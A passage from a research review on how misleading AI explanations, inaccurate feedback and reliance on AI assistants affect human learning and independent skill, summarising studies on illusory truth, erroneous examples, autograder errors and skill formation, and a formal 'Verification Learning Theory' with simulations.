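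Knowing the subject doesn't fully prevent this. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, found that repetition made false statements more believable even to people who could give the right answer on a separate test. One statement was that a sari is the skirt Scottish men wear. The error-correction rule doesn't predict this, since these people already knew the right answer. But rating a false claim slightly higher falls far short of accepting it.

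When an AI repeats a false reason across many cases, each right answer may make the reason seem better supported. The repetition itself may also make the reason more believable, though it is less clear how long that effect would last. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) tested people at four intervals and found that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.68 points on a 7-point scale within minutes, but by only 0.14 points after a month. A false reason that someone reads once may therefore lose most of its extra credibility within weeks, but a person who uses the same AI every day could keep seeing it.

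## What classroom research says about wrong explanations and feedback

Education researchers have studied for decades what students learn from feedback, including incorrect feedback. They have also studied how teachers can use mistakes to teach. Few of these studies pair right answers with wrong reasons, but they help explain when false information hinders learning and when it helps.

### What different kinds of feedback teach

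Suppose a student says that 0.34 is larger than 0.9. A teacher can say the answer is wrong, give the right answer, or explain that the first digit after the decimal point counts tenths, and nine tenths is more than three. Saying the answer is wrong alerts the student to a mistake, and giving the right answer fixes this one problem. The explanation also gives the student a rule for other problems, which is useful only if the rule is true.

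*The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) combined 435 studies with more than 61,000 participants. On average, feedback improved learning by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.48), but the effect depended heavily on how much information the feedback contained. According to *Real-time cognitive-affective dynamics of failure feedback in a technology-based learning task*, this research found the weakest effects for feedback on correctness alone and the strongest for feedback rich in information.

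When an AI gives right answers with misleading explanations, its users should still learn something from the answers, though good explanations could teach them more. This fits the architecture experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, in which people given misleading explanations still improved.

Students can't learn from an explanation they don't use, even a good one. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) describes a two-year trial by Oreopoulos and Low in which 18 middle schools added the AI tutor Khanmigo to daily remedial mathematics sessions. Nearly every student tried it, but the median student engaged with it in only 17% of sessions.

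The order of events may matter too. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) describes three experiments by Gajos and Mamykina (2022) in which people judged the nutrients in meals. They learned from an AI's explanations when the AI gave no recommendation, and from a correct explanation that followed their own answer. But when they decided first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation together, they learned no more than people who were told only whether they were right. Perhaps the recommendation gave them little reason to work through the explanation. If so, a false explanation presented the same way might do little harm, because people would hardly take it in.

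Feedback can also make people worse at a task. Kluger and DeNisi's *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996) combined 607 results and found an average improvement of 0.41 standard deviations, but more than a third of the interventions lowered performance. Neither chance nor whether the feedback was positive or negative could explain this. Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback works less well when it shifts people's attention from the task to themselves. True feedback can do that as easily as false feedback, so a drop in performance doesn't by itself show that someone has learned something false.

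### When the feedback is wrong

In *An Examination of the Effects of Feedback Accuracy on Academic Task Acquisition*, Hirst (2013) had 64 undergraduates learn the made-up names of five shapes. They picked one of five names for each shape, and a computer responded "Correct" or "Incorrect". At first, this feedback was accurate 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time, depending on the group. After 160 to 300 attempts, every group received fully accurate feedback. The instructions did not include a warning that the feedback might be wrong.

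The table shows how many of the 16 people in each group that received inaccurate feedback learned the names, which Hirst defined as getting 15 right in a row.

| Accuracy of early feedback | Learned while feedback was inaccurate | Learned after it became accurate | Never learned | Average attempts needed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 14 | 2 | 136 |
| 50% | 0 | 12 | 4 | 102 |
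| 75% | 4 | 10 | 2 | 54 |

The group whose feedback was 75% accurate did not differ significantly from the group whose feedback was always accurate, so learners may be able to cope with occasional errors. The other two groups did significantly worse than the group with always accurate feedback, even after their own feedback improved. They may have learned wrong names, but some may instead have stopped paying attention to the feedback, since nobody told them it had become reliable.

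Their answers suggest that wrong feedback mostly kept people guessing. Most people chose any one wrong name no more often than expected by chance. But in 14 cases in the 25% group and four in the 50% group, someone gave a shape the same wrong name more than half the time. These people seem to have learned the wrong name, which is reasonable when a computer repeatedly marks a wrong answer correct.

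In *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023) studied wrong feedback in a university programming course. Students described in plain English what a piece of code does, and an AI grader marked each description right or wrong. Below the mark, students always saw good sample answers and often a diagram of the code. They knew the grader made mistakes, because they had used it for homework and their instructor had discussed it. On average, they thought it accepted about a tenth of wrong answers and rejected about a third of right ones.

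The researchers analysed data from 29 students who worked through the problems in an interview and 36 who did so alone in an online survey. To produce more errors, they had the software mark two of the problems right and two wrong, whatever the student wrote. Students then tackled slightly altered versions, for example with "less than" changed to "greater than". The table shows the estimated chance of getting an altered problem right.

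| Student's first answer | Setting | After a correct mark | After an incorrect mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Interview | 40.3% | 28.8% |
| Wrong | Survey | 37.2% | 16.3% |
| Right | Interview | 67.1% | 61.7% |
| Right | Survey | 67.0% | 36.3% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one for right answers in the interviews. The researchers couldn't randomly choose who would write a wrong answer, so they adjusted for factors such as the problem and the student's confidence. The low figure for right answers in the survey may overstate the harm to understanding. In 22 of the 23 cases where a student had a right answer rejected and then got the altered problem wrong, the new answer still showed a correct understanding of the code, but students had often reworded their answers and made them too vague.

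The more serious harm came when the grader accepted wrong answers. Students told they were "right" spent less time on the feedback, and many skipped the sample answers. Some who read them decided that their wrong answer was "similar" to the sample. Students in the survey recognised their mistake an estimated 75% of the time when the grader marked the answer wrong, but only 20% of the time when it marked the answer right. Students who noticed the grader's mistake did about as well later as those whose wrong answers it had marked wrong.

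These students saw a correct explanation with a false mark above it. Someone who gets a right answer with a wrong reason from an AI has the opposite problem. Skipping the explanation would protect that person. Some of these students read the sample answers looking for agreement and overlooked differences, and reading the AI's explanation that way would make the wrong reason easier to accept.

### When an AI tutor is wrong

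How often AI tutors make mistakes depends greatly on the subject and on who supervises them. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in British classrooms, expert tutors supervised Google's LearnLM, and reviewers found only five factual errors in the 3,617 messages it drafted. The University of Wollongong describes tests of SmartTest, a chatbot for law students, in which 40–54% of conversations about problem scenarios contained inaccurate or misleading feedback. The rate fell to 6–27% for simpler questions. These rates aren't directly comparable with LearnLM's because each conversation contains several messages, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap.

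Some mistakes are easier to notice than others. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined AI feedback on statistics exams. In a question about owning dogs and cats, the AI invented birds and fish, which a student would probably spot. But in eight cases, it treated ordinal variables, whose categories have an order (such as "low, medium, high"), as nominal ones, whose categories have no order (such as eye colour). A student who believed this would learn the wrong rule for choosing statistical methods. According to the paper, such explanations still sound correct, and students are probably not used to receiving false information in class.

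In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether learners catch errors like these. They built an introductory statistics chatbot that made specific factual errors. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), 177 college students and other adults used it while working through practice problems, and they could also consult an online textbook and search the web. Participants had some warning that errors might occur, because the researchers asked them to report any problem with the chatbot's answers and paid a small bonus for doing so.

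Even so, learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for those who didn't. Learners could use the chatbot while answering these problems, so the gap partly reflects false information that they used immediately and may soon have forgotten. The errors were false statements about the subject that led to wrong answers, so a false reason for a right answer would not cause the same immediate drop.

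Making learners more suspicious doesn't necessarily teach them what is true, because a learner who rejects a false reason still has to find the right one. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led learners to adopt fewer of its wrong answers but had mixed effects on learning. Shorter responses helped learners spot faulty logic but didn't make them consult other sources more.

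### When mistakes help people learn

Teachers sometimes show students a wrong solution and ask them to find and fix the mistake. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) describes a study by McLaren and colleagues that tested this with middle-school students working on decimals. The wrong solutions came from common misconceptions, such as the idea that a decimal with more digits is always larger. Students who explained and corrected these solutions did better on a delayed test than students who only solved problems.

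Dieterich, Rumann and Rodemer (2025) reviewed 40 studies of such *erroneous examples* in mathematics, medicine and science. *Wrong answers, right learning*, a summary for teachers from the University of Maine at Presque Isle, reports that the examples can teach students what to do and what not to do. The benefit depends on how difficult the task is, how much students already know, and whether they get prompts and feedback. The summary recommends asking "Why is this step wrong?" and explaining the error.

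*A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined 42 papers that compared erroneous examples with correct ones or with ordinary problem-solving. Students given erroneous examples scored 0.136 standard deviations higher on average, a small benefit that would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Erroneous examples helped more when students had to explain the error or received an explanation of it.

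Other results are less favourable. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (2023) found that correct examples alone helped more than incorrect examples alone or a mix of the two. Burr, Vorobeva and colleagues, in *Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning*, found no benefit from adding incorrect examples to an online fractions tutor.

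The mathematics meta-analysis also found that asking students to explain examples reduced the benefit, which seems to contradict Alemdag and colleagues. One possible reason is that a correct example already shows how to solve the problem, but a wrong example teaches little until the student works out what is wrong with it.

Narayan tried the method on people learning to predict a robot. In one task, a taxi robot had to deliver a package while weighing the penalty for each move against the penalty for driving through mud. All 39 participants watched demonstrations and then practised predicting the robot's route. One group only gave a route, and another also explained it. A third group first saw a wrong route based on a common misconception and explained the mistake, then gave and explained the correct route.

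The three groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the robot's behavior, either immediately or a day or so later, or in how much they felt their understanding had improved (p = .252). According to the abstract, erroneous examples improved retention, but the changes between the two tests were not significant either. With only 12 people in the group that saw wrong routes, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. Some participants also wrote very short or nonsensical explanations, so they may never have thought about the mistakes.

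People may misjudge what helps them. In pilot tests, Narayan noticed that people often rated a practice question as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. A false reason that fits someone's expectations could therefore feel more useful than a correction.

Metcalfe, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe recent evidence that people's own mistakes can also help them learn under particular feedback conditions. People are often more likely to remember the right answer after a mistake if they had been confident in the wrong one, which psychologists call the *hypercorrection effect*. One explanation is that the surprise makes people pay closer attention to the correction. Under the error-correction rule, a confident mistake also produces a large error to learn from.

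Students can even benefit from trying problems before anyone has taught them how. For example, a class might try to invent a measure of an athlete's consistency before the teacher introduces the standard deviation. Most students will fail, but they will see why simpler measures don't work. Trattner notes in a review of this research that people do learn from failed attempts followed by the answer or a lesson, though not always as much as from successful ones. In a school mathematics trial by Bastani and colleagues, a chatbot that gave hints, leaving students something to attempt, largely avoided the harm caused by one that gave answers.

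Making mistakes on purpose may also help. In *Deliberate Erring Improves Far Transfer of Learning More Than Errorless Elaboration*, Wong (2023) found that people who deliberately made errors and corrected them applied what they had learned to distant subjects better than people who corrected someone else's errors. People who make an error on purpose know where it is, so they won't mistake it for the truth.

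### Why an unmarked wrong reason is different

When mistakes help learners, the learners know or find out that something is wrong, think about what it is, and get a correct explanation. Right answers with misleading reasons usually provide none of these conditions.

| Situation | Does the learner know there is an error? | Does the learner look for it? | Does a correct account follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
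| Wrong solution used as an exercise | Yes | Yes, if asked to explain or fix it | Yes, if taught well |
| Confident mistake that someone corrects | Yes, after the correction | Often, because of the surprise | Yes |
| Failed attempt before a lesson | Yes, by the end of the lesson | Yes, while trying to solve the problem | Yes |
| Wrong answer that a grader accepts | Usually not | Rarely | It may be on screen, but many skip it |
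| Right AI answer with a wrong reason | No | There is no obvious cause to | Usually not |

A teacher could make a good exercise of the flower puzzle by telling the class that "flowers" is the right word to discard but that the explanation about colours is wrong. She could ask for a better explanation, then confirm that the other words are names of flowers. Students would probably remember the false reason as a trap. A student who gets the same answer and explanation from a chatbot has no sign that the explanation is wrong.

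Feedback has to make clear to learners whether their answer is right or wrong. Hirst also taught four preschool children facts such as which river on a map was the Danube. In the task where feedback was always accurate, one girl kept choosing the same wrong option because the experimenter responded to her errors only with neutral phrases such as "Nice try". She learned the answer some time after he began telling her that her choice was wrong and that she might try a different one.

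Outcome feedback can't provide this sign either, because it only confirms that "flowers" is correct. Making a correct account available may help a little, as the style descriptions may have in the architecture experiment. But many of the programming students skipped the accurate sample answers directly below the mark.

### Why beginners depend more on the explanation

Beginners benefit most from explanations, so they have the most to lose when an AI's explanations are false. Someone who already knows why an answer is right can ignore the AI's reason for it, but a beginner often knows no other explanation. Trattner notes that worked examples teach novices well, and Li, Hsu and colleagues cite research in which weaker students benefited more from learning why an answer was right or wrong than from being told only whether it was right.

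Beginners are also less able to catch the mistakes. In the experiment with the statistics chatbot, some learners checked an answer only if it seemed to conflict with what they already knew. That works for an expert, but someone who knows nothing about ordinal variables will see no conflict in a false statement about them. Stevens News reports that errors lowered practice scores more for people with less prior knowledge. One student in the programming study, who got every problem wrong, said they couldn't tell whether the grader was right and so agreed with it by default.

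But knowing more doesn't always help. In the survey half of the programming study, when the grader accepted a wrong answer, the stronger students' estimated chance of solving the altered problem fell from 45% to 19%, while the weaker students' fell from 24% to 11%. The stronger students' larger drop partly reflects their higher starting point, since both groups lost more than half of their chance of success. But the stronger students were also less likely to notice the grader's mistake (18% against 28%), possibly because they were more confident in their wrong answers. General ability in a subject may therefore offer little protection against a false reason unless the person knows the particular fact that contradicts it.

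## How judgment weakens when people stop checking

A false reason can mislead only someone who pays attention to it, but AI help can weaken judgment even when it gives no false reasons. People who trust an AI's answers have little need to work cases out for themselves, and without practice their skill at judging them fades or never develops.

A persuasive explanation may add to the problem by making a check seem unnecessary, but this is still mostly a hypothesis. The experiments that measure the effect of lost practice tested AI help in general, and none compared sound reasons with misleading ones.

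### Why an accurate AI may teach less

Trattner gives the example of a claim that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who don't exercise regularly. The only evidence is a trial in trained athletes, so the right response is to withhold judgment. If an AI says that the evidence is insufficient, a person who only has to give a verdict can copy that answer without reading about the trial.

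Now suppose the person has to say which change to the trial would alter the verdict: running it for ten weeks instead of eight, using a cycling test instead of a running test, or recruiting adults who rarely exercise. The AI's verdict doesn't contain the answer, so the person has to check the claim by comparing the people it covers with the people in the trial. This also gives practice in a rule that works on other topics, which is that a finding may not hold for people unlike those studied.

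Trattner's Verification Learning Theory, published in October 2026, builds on this difference. According to the theory, people learn to judge claims mainly by checking them themselves. Some tasks force people to check, but when they can copy the AI's answer instead, they check only if they doubt the AI or trust their own judgment more. An AI that is always right gives them no reason to doubt it, so they may learn less from it than from one they know to be fallible. Trattner calls this the *accuracy paradox*.

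Older research on automated aids supports the idea that people check an aid more when they doubt it. People monitor an aid less once it has proved reliable. Bahner and colleagues (2008) found that people who had experienced an aid's failures checked its advice more than people who had only heard about them.

### The theory in formulas

The theory treats perceived reliability as a weighted average of what people hear about the AI and what they see it do:

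R = (k × r + m) / (k + n)

Here r is the reliability they were told to expect, n is the number of answers they have seen, and m is how many of those were right. The weight k is the number of observed answers that r counts for.

If the task forces a check, the chance of a check is 1. Otherwise, Trattner's simulations use this formula:

chance of a check = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = a + b × (1 − R) + c − f

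The number e is about 2.718. The value a sets how often people check an AI they believe is always right, and b sets how strongly doubt increases checking. The value c is the person's confidence in their own judgment, and f is the effort a check takes. When x is 0, the chance is 50%.

After each practice claim, the person reads a correct explanation that names the relevant rule. The strength of that rule in memory is:

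S = ln(s + the sum of w × t^(−d) over all practice claims)

Here, ln is the natural logarithm, and s reflects what the person knew before practice. The weight w is 1 if the person made a check, even an unsuccessful one, and a small fraction, ε, if they only read the explanation. The variable t is the time in seconds since the practice claim, with time between sessions counting for less than time within them. The decay rate of the memory, d, is higher when the rule is already strong, which is why learning from spaced practice lasts longer than learning from cramming.

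Strength determines the chance p that the person recognises that a new claim calls for the rule:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(S − h) / v))

The threshold is h, and v is random variation. If the person must accept, reject or withhold judgment and has no other leaning, their accuracy is e^(g × p) / (e^(g × p) + 2). Here g is how strongly recognising the rule pulls them towards the right response, and the 2 represents the two wrong responses.

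Suppose a trainee practises on 24 claims, eight for each of three rules. She hears that the AI is wrong 20% of the time, but it is right every time. With r = 0.8, k = 10, a = −2, b = 10, c = 0 and f = 0, she has a 50% chance of checking the first claim. After ten right answers, R is (8 + 10) / 20 = 0.9, and her chance of checking has fallen to 27%. By the last claim, it is 20%. She makes about seven checks, or roughly two per rule.

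Ninety days later, each check still adds about 0.04 to the sum, and each explanation she read without checking adds 0.006. (This assumes ε = 0.15, keeps d at 0.25 for simplicity, and counts time between sessions at one twentieth.) With s = 0.05, her total for each rule is 0.05 + 2 × 0.04 + 6 × 0.006 = 0.166, and its logarithm is −1.80. The table compares her with two other trainees, using h = −2, v = 0.5 and g = 1.5. Random guessing would give 33% accuracy.

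| Practice | Checks per rule | Strength after 90 days | Chance of recognising the rule | Accuracy on new claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task forces every check | 8 of 8 | −0.99 | 88% | 65% |
| The trainee hears that the AI errs, but it never does | About 2 of 8 | −1.80 | 60% | 55% |
| The trainee hears that the AI is always right, and it is | About 1 of 8 | −2.03 | 49% | 51% |

### What the simulations show

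Trattner ran the model with 1,000 sets of values and tested the simulated people 90 days after practice. In the baseline, they could copy from an AI they knew was always right. Compared with the baseline, forcing them to check every claim raised later accuracy by a median of 5.8 percentage points. Using an AI that made errors raised it by 3.6 points, and falsely telling them that the AI made errors raised it by 2.4. They checked 57% of claims when the AI made errors, 40% when they were only told it did, and 16% in the baseline.

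As Trattner says, these simulations are not evidence about people. Even the direction of the results follows from the formulas, because in them checking an explanation always adds more to memory than reading it without checking. The sizes depend on values that Trattner had to assume, especially ε. The gain from forced checks falls from 5.8 points to 2.9 when ε is fixed at 0.3, and to 1.0 when it is fixed at 0.6. People who learn a lot by reading correct explanations, who may include many beginners, would therefore lose little by not checking.

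The simulations show how good scores during practice could hide a lack of learning. With an AI that was supposedly always right, the simulated people who did best in practice tended to do worse 90 days later, because they had copied more.

The theory's most distinctive prediction is that doubting the AI makes no difference once the task forces people to check. On a rival account, doubt also makes people check more thoroughly or read the explanation more closely. The two would be hard to tell apart, because even if doubt made each check 50% more valuable, the simulated difference would be only about half a point. An experiment to rule out a difference of two points would need about 530 people per group. Trattner has proposed such an experiment but has not run it.

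The theory also describes people learning rules in training. It doesn't cover what happens to skills people already have, or everyday work in which an AI's errors go unnoticed. It therefore better explains how a skill might fail to form than how an expert might lose one.

### When the explanation is wrong

In the theory, a correct explanation follows every claim and comes from a source other than the AI. Most people who use a chatbot get only the chatbot's own explanation, which may be misleading.

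If the answers are still right, perceived reliability rises as before, because the first formula depends only on the answers, so people stop checking just as quickly. But the explanations they read without checking no longer strengthen the right rule. In the worked example, the trainee who made two checks per rule would lose the 0.036 that came from reading, and her accuracy would fall from 55% to about 51%. The misleading explanations might also teach her a wrong rule. The theory doesn't include wrong rules, so this calculation extends the theory and leaves out any harm from learning them.

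Misleading explanations also change who is most at risk. People who learn a lot from reading can safely skip checking when explanations are correct, but not when they are false.

Those checks may also be less useful. Trattner counts a failed check in full because a correct explanation follows and corrects the person. A misleading explanation leaves the mistake uncorrected, and might even persuade someone whose check succeeded that their reasoning was wrong.

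A persuasive explanation could reduce checking by making the answer seem more certain or by lowering people's confidence in their own judgment. The experiments on innovation proposals and hiring fit this idea, since written reasons made people follow the AI more without improving their decisions. But neither experiment measured what people could do later without the AI. An unconvincing explanation may make people check more, which could explain the higher workload ratings in the architecture experiment.

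### What people learn when the answer comes with the reason

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) directly tests whether people learn from an explanation when they already have the answer. In its experiments, participants decided which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up three times with different meals, first to measure what participants knew, then with some kind of help, and finally to test what they had learned.

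The researchers randomly assigned facts to different kinds of help. For some facts, participants answered alone and then learned only whether they were right. For others, they also got a short explanation after answering. For the rest, a simulated AI helped them answer. Its recommendations were always right, and its explanations were the same as those given as feedback. The table shows the average improvement as a share of the improvement possible, so someone who rose from 50% to 75% would score 0.5.

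| Experiment | Help from the AI | Learning with the AI | Learning from "right" or "wrong" alone | Learning from "right" or "wrong" with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (251 people) | Recommendation and explanation together | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Second (268 people) | Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Third (221 people) | Explanation without a recommendation | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

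People made better decisions while using any of the three kinds of AI help, but only the explanation without a recommendation taught them more than being marked right or wrong. A replication of the third experiment found the same pattern.

Gajos and Mamykina suspect that people thought through the explanation only when they needed it to find the answer. This seems likely, but the screen design may also have contributed. Green arrows pointed to the recommended meal in the first two experiments and to the explanation in the third. The final questions also came within minutes, so the results don't show how long the learning lasted.

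People who enjoy demanding thinking learned more than others did when the AI gave an explanation without an answer (0.388 versus 0.255).

### Practice with AI and performance without it

Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about a thousand high-school students to practice math with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, a version designed to give hints instead of solutions, or no AI. Fan (2026) reports in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that the plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127% and caused no detectable loss on the exam. Tsipursky (2026) notes in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that this version didn't detectably improve exam scores either.

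Both chatbots used the same model, so the difference presumably comes from how they helped. The trial doesn't show whether the chatbot's explanations mattered, because no group got answers without explanations.

Programmers also seem to learn less about a new tool when they use an AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 people with programming experience to complete two tasks using Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01). The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

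The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI ran into more errors and learned by fixing them. That would fit the idea that checking builds skill, but this comparison was exploratory. The result is also about learning a new skill, since nobody knew the library beforehand.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested people on tasks that most adults can already do. In two experiments they solved fraction problems, and in a third they answered reading questions from a college entrance exam. A random subset of participants had access to GPT-5. It had been given each problem and its solution, and would provide the answer on request. The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem and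 lost nothing for wrong answers.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone after AI help | Solved by the group without AI | Skipped after AI help | Skipped by the group without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second, fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Third, reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one for skipping in the second experiment. The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but weak participants with AI could reach that cutoff by copying the AI's answers, so the AI group kept almost all its members while the group without AI lost about a quarter. The second experiment instead screened people with a test before any AI help, and the gap shrank from 17 points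 to 6.

Liu and colleagues argue that AI help makes people less persistent. Even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, the skipping could explain at most about half of the gap in each experiment. The rest might come from less practice or less careful work. These people had lost the AI only moments earlier, so the results don't show a lasting loss of skill. Unaided problems may just have felt slow and tiresome by comparison.

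Researchers running online experiments also have trouble stopping participants from using AI when they're assigned to work without it. In two early pilots by Shen and Tamkin, about 35% and 25% of these participants used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin later used screen recordings to verify that people followed the rules. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use other help, but the comparison would be less reliable if anyone used it on the final problems.

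### When the help did no harm

AI help doesn't always make people less accurate. In the logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, the group with cheap hints was about as accurate as the group without AI, though it finished more slowly.

Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested management consultants on data-science tasks outside their expertise. They reported the results in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, an early version of a paper that *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2026. Half the consultants received ChatGPT and training in using it, while the others received training in ordinary online resources. Among the 487 who completed two tasks, the ChatGPT group scored 49 points higher on coding, 20 on statistics and 18 on prediction. Both groups then answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and their results did not differ.

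The consultants who used ChatGPT therefore did much better work than the others but learned no more or less. Five questions are too few to detect a modest difference in learning, and some were only loosely related to the tasks, such as one that asked for the chance of getting three heads in a row.

Wiles and colleagues also found a change in trust that could reduce checking. They designed the tasks so that ChatGPT couldn't solve them alone. Yet after working with it, consultants were 5 to 10 percentage points more confident than the other group that it could solve four new problems that were beyond it. In Verification Learning Theory, seeing an AI's errors makes it seem less reliable, but people have to notice the errors first. These consultants may have missed the errors, or remembered how useful ChatGPT was overall.

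Fan reviews other experiments with better results. In a study of 211 people, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test taken without it by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Yizhou Fan and colleagues (2025) found in an experiment with 117 people that ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to what people learned.

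An AI can also help by assessing people's own attempts. Kumar and colleagues (2026) had people practise empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. Among 968 participants, this improved performance by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. The AI's help didn't replace practice, because the learners did the communicating themselves. Tsipursky describes a longer study in which customer-support agents seemed to keep some of their gains when their AI assistant was unavailable.

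### Whether the way people use AI explains the difference

Many researchers conclude that AI harms learning more when people ask for answers than when they ask for hints or explanations. But randomly assigning people to use an AI doesn't control how they use it. Fan's review separates the effects of the help that researchers assigned from links with how people chose to use it. None of the experiments in the review randomly assigned how much thinking people did for themselves.

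In the second fractions experiment, 61% of the people with access to the AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, 27% said mainly for hints or clarification, and 12% said they had not used it. When they later worked alone, these groups solved 65%, 76% and 89% of the problems respectively, compared with 77% in the group that never had access. Because people chose how to use the AI, we can't conclude from these scores that asking for answers caused the low score or that hints were harmless.

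But people who had the AI and didn't use it scored 12 points higher than the group without access, and an unused AI is unlikely to have made them better at fractions. They were probably more able or more motivated from the start. Similar differences could partly explain why people who asked for answers scored low. Liu and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups on the initial test, but that test had only three easy problems and could have missed them.

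Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of people using the AI and sorted them into six patterns.

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
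| Began with a few questions, then left all the coding to the AI | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or verify their code | 4 | 24% |

The people with the lowest scores asked the AI plenty of questions, but they also relied on it to do the checking. This fits Verification Learning Theory well, but four people are far too few to establish it. They may have needed so much help because they found the tasks especially hard.

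Contractor and Reyes found a similar pattern. People who asked the AI for explanations gained the most, while people who had it write for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it. In both studies, people who asked for explanations tended to learn better, but neither study tested the effect of misleading explanations.

Wu and colleagues tried to separate asking for help from thinking first by measuring the share of time on each puzzle that people worked alone before requesting a hint. After accounting for initial ability, they found that people who worked alone for a larger share of the time improved more, and that the number of hints requested made no measurable difference. One extra minute of independent work in the 20-minute phase was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers later.

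This is close to Trattner's distinction between checking an answer and copying it. But the estimate was barely distinguishable from zero, and people chose when to ask for a hint. Fast learners may have waited longer because they expected to solve the puzzle themselves.

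## What happens over weeks and months of use

Most of the experiments on lost practice tested people within minutes of removing the AI, so they can't show whether a loss lasts or grows. A few studies have measured unaided performance repeatedly over weeks, months or years. None varied the reasons people saw, so they all concern AI help in general.

### A month of judging news with a chatbot

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) asked people to tell real news items from fabricated ones in three sessions, two weeks apart. Each item was a headline with an image. In every session, participants judged four items alone (two real and two AI-generated), discussed them with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, judged them again, and then judged four new items alone. Of the 105 people who started, 28 dropped out and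 the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks, which left 67.

The researchers instructed the chatbot to talk people out of wrong answers and to support right ones. They tested it on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong, so its verdicts in the study were probably almost always right. People who started with a wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations. Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points on average after people talked to the chatbot, but their unaided scores fell.

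| Unaided accuracy | Change from week 0 to week 4 | p value |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the session | −6.8 points | .127 |
| Straight after using the chatbot | −15.3 points | < .001 |
| Straight after, fake items only | about −26 points | < .001 |
| Straight after, real items only | about −3 points | .62 |

The last two rows are estimates from the trend over the three sessions. Almost all of the decline came from fake items. People seem to have become worse at telling real items from fake ones, at least in the minutes after using the chatbot. If they had only become more willing to call items real, their accuracy on real items would have risen, and it didn't.

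A lasting loss of skill should also lower scores at the start of the next session, since two weeks away from the task would hardly restore it. But those scores fell less than half as much as scores at the end. Rani and colleagues therefore suspect that tiredness or short-term dependence on the chatbot caused part of the steeper decline. Participants could have been through 36 rounds of conversation before they reached the final items. However, tiredness would have lowered the final scores in week 0 too, so it could explain a decline over the month only if it got worse each session, perhaps because paid participants lost interest.

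The contrast between the two measures is also uncertain. The declines differ by 8.5 points, but the published statistics imply a margin of error on that difference of about 12 points either way, if the two estimates are independent. Lasting loss could therefore account for anywhere from none to nearly all of the decline straight after use.

Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group that judged the same items without a chatbot. Such a group would have helped a great deal, because scores could have fallen for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. The researchers spread the 49 remaining items over the three sessions, so the fakes in week 4 may have been harder. People may also take less care the third time they do a test.

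The study also didn't vary the chatbot's reasons or report how many were sound. Participants may have seen some right answers with misleading reasons. In a small pilot test, the chatbot classified every item correctly when it could see the image and search the web for the headline. Without the search, it was right on only about half of the items it was willing to classify. In the study itself, it sometimes pointed to visual clues such as odd shadows, although its right answers may have come from the search results.

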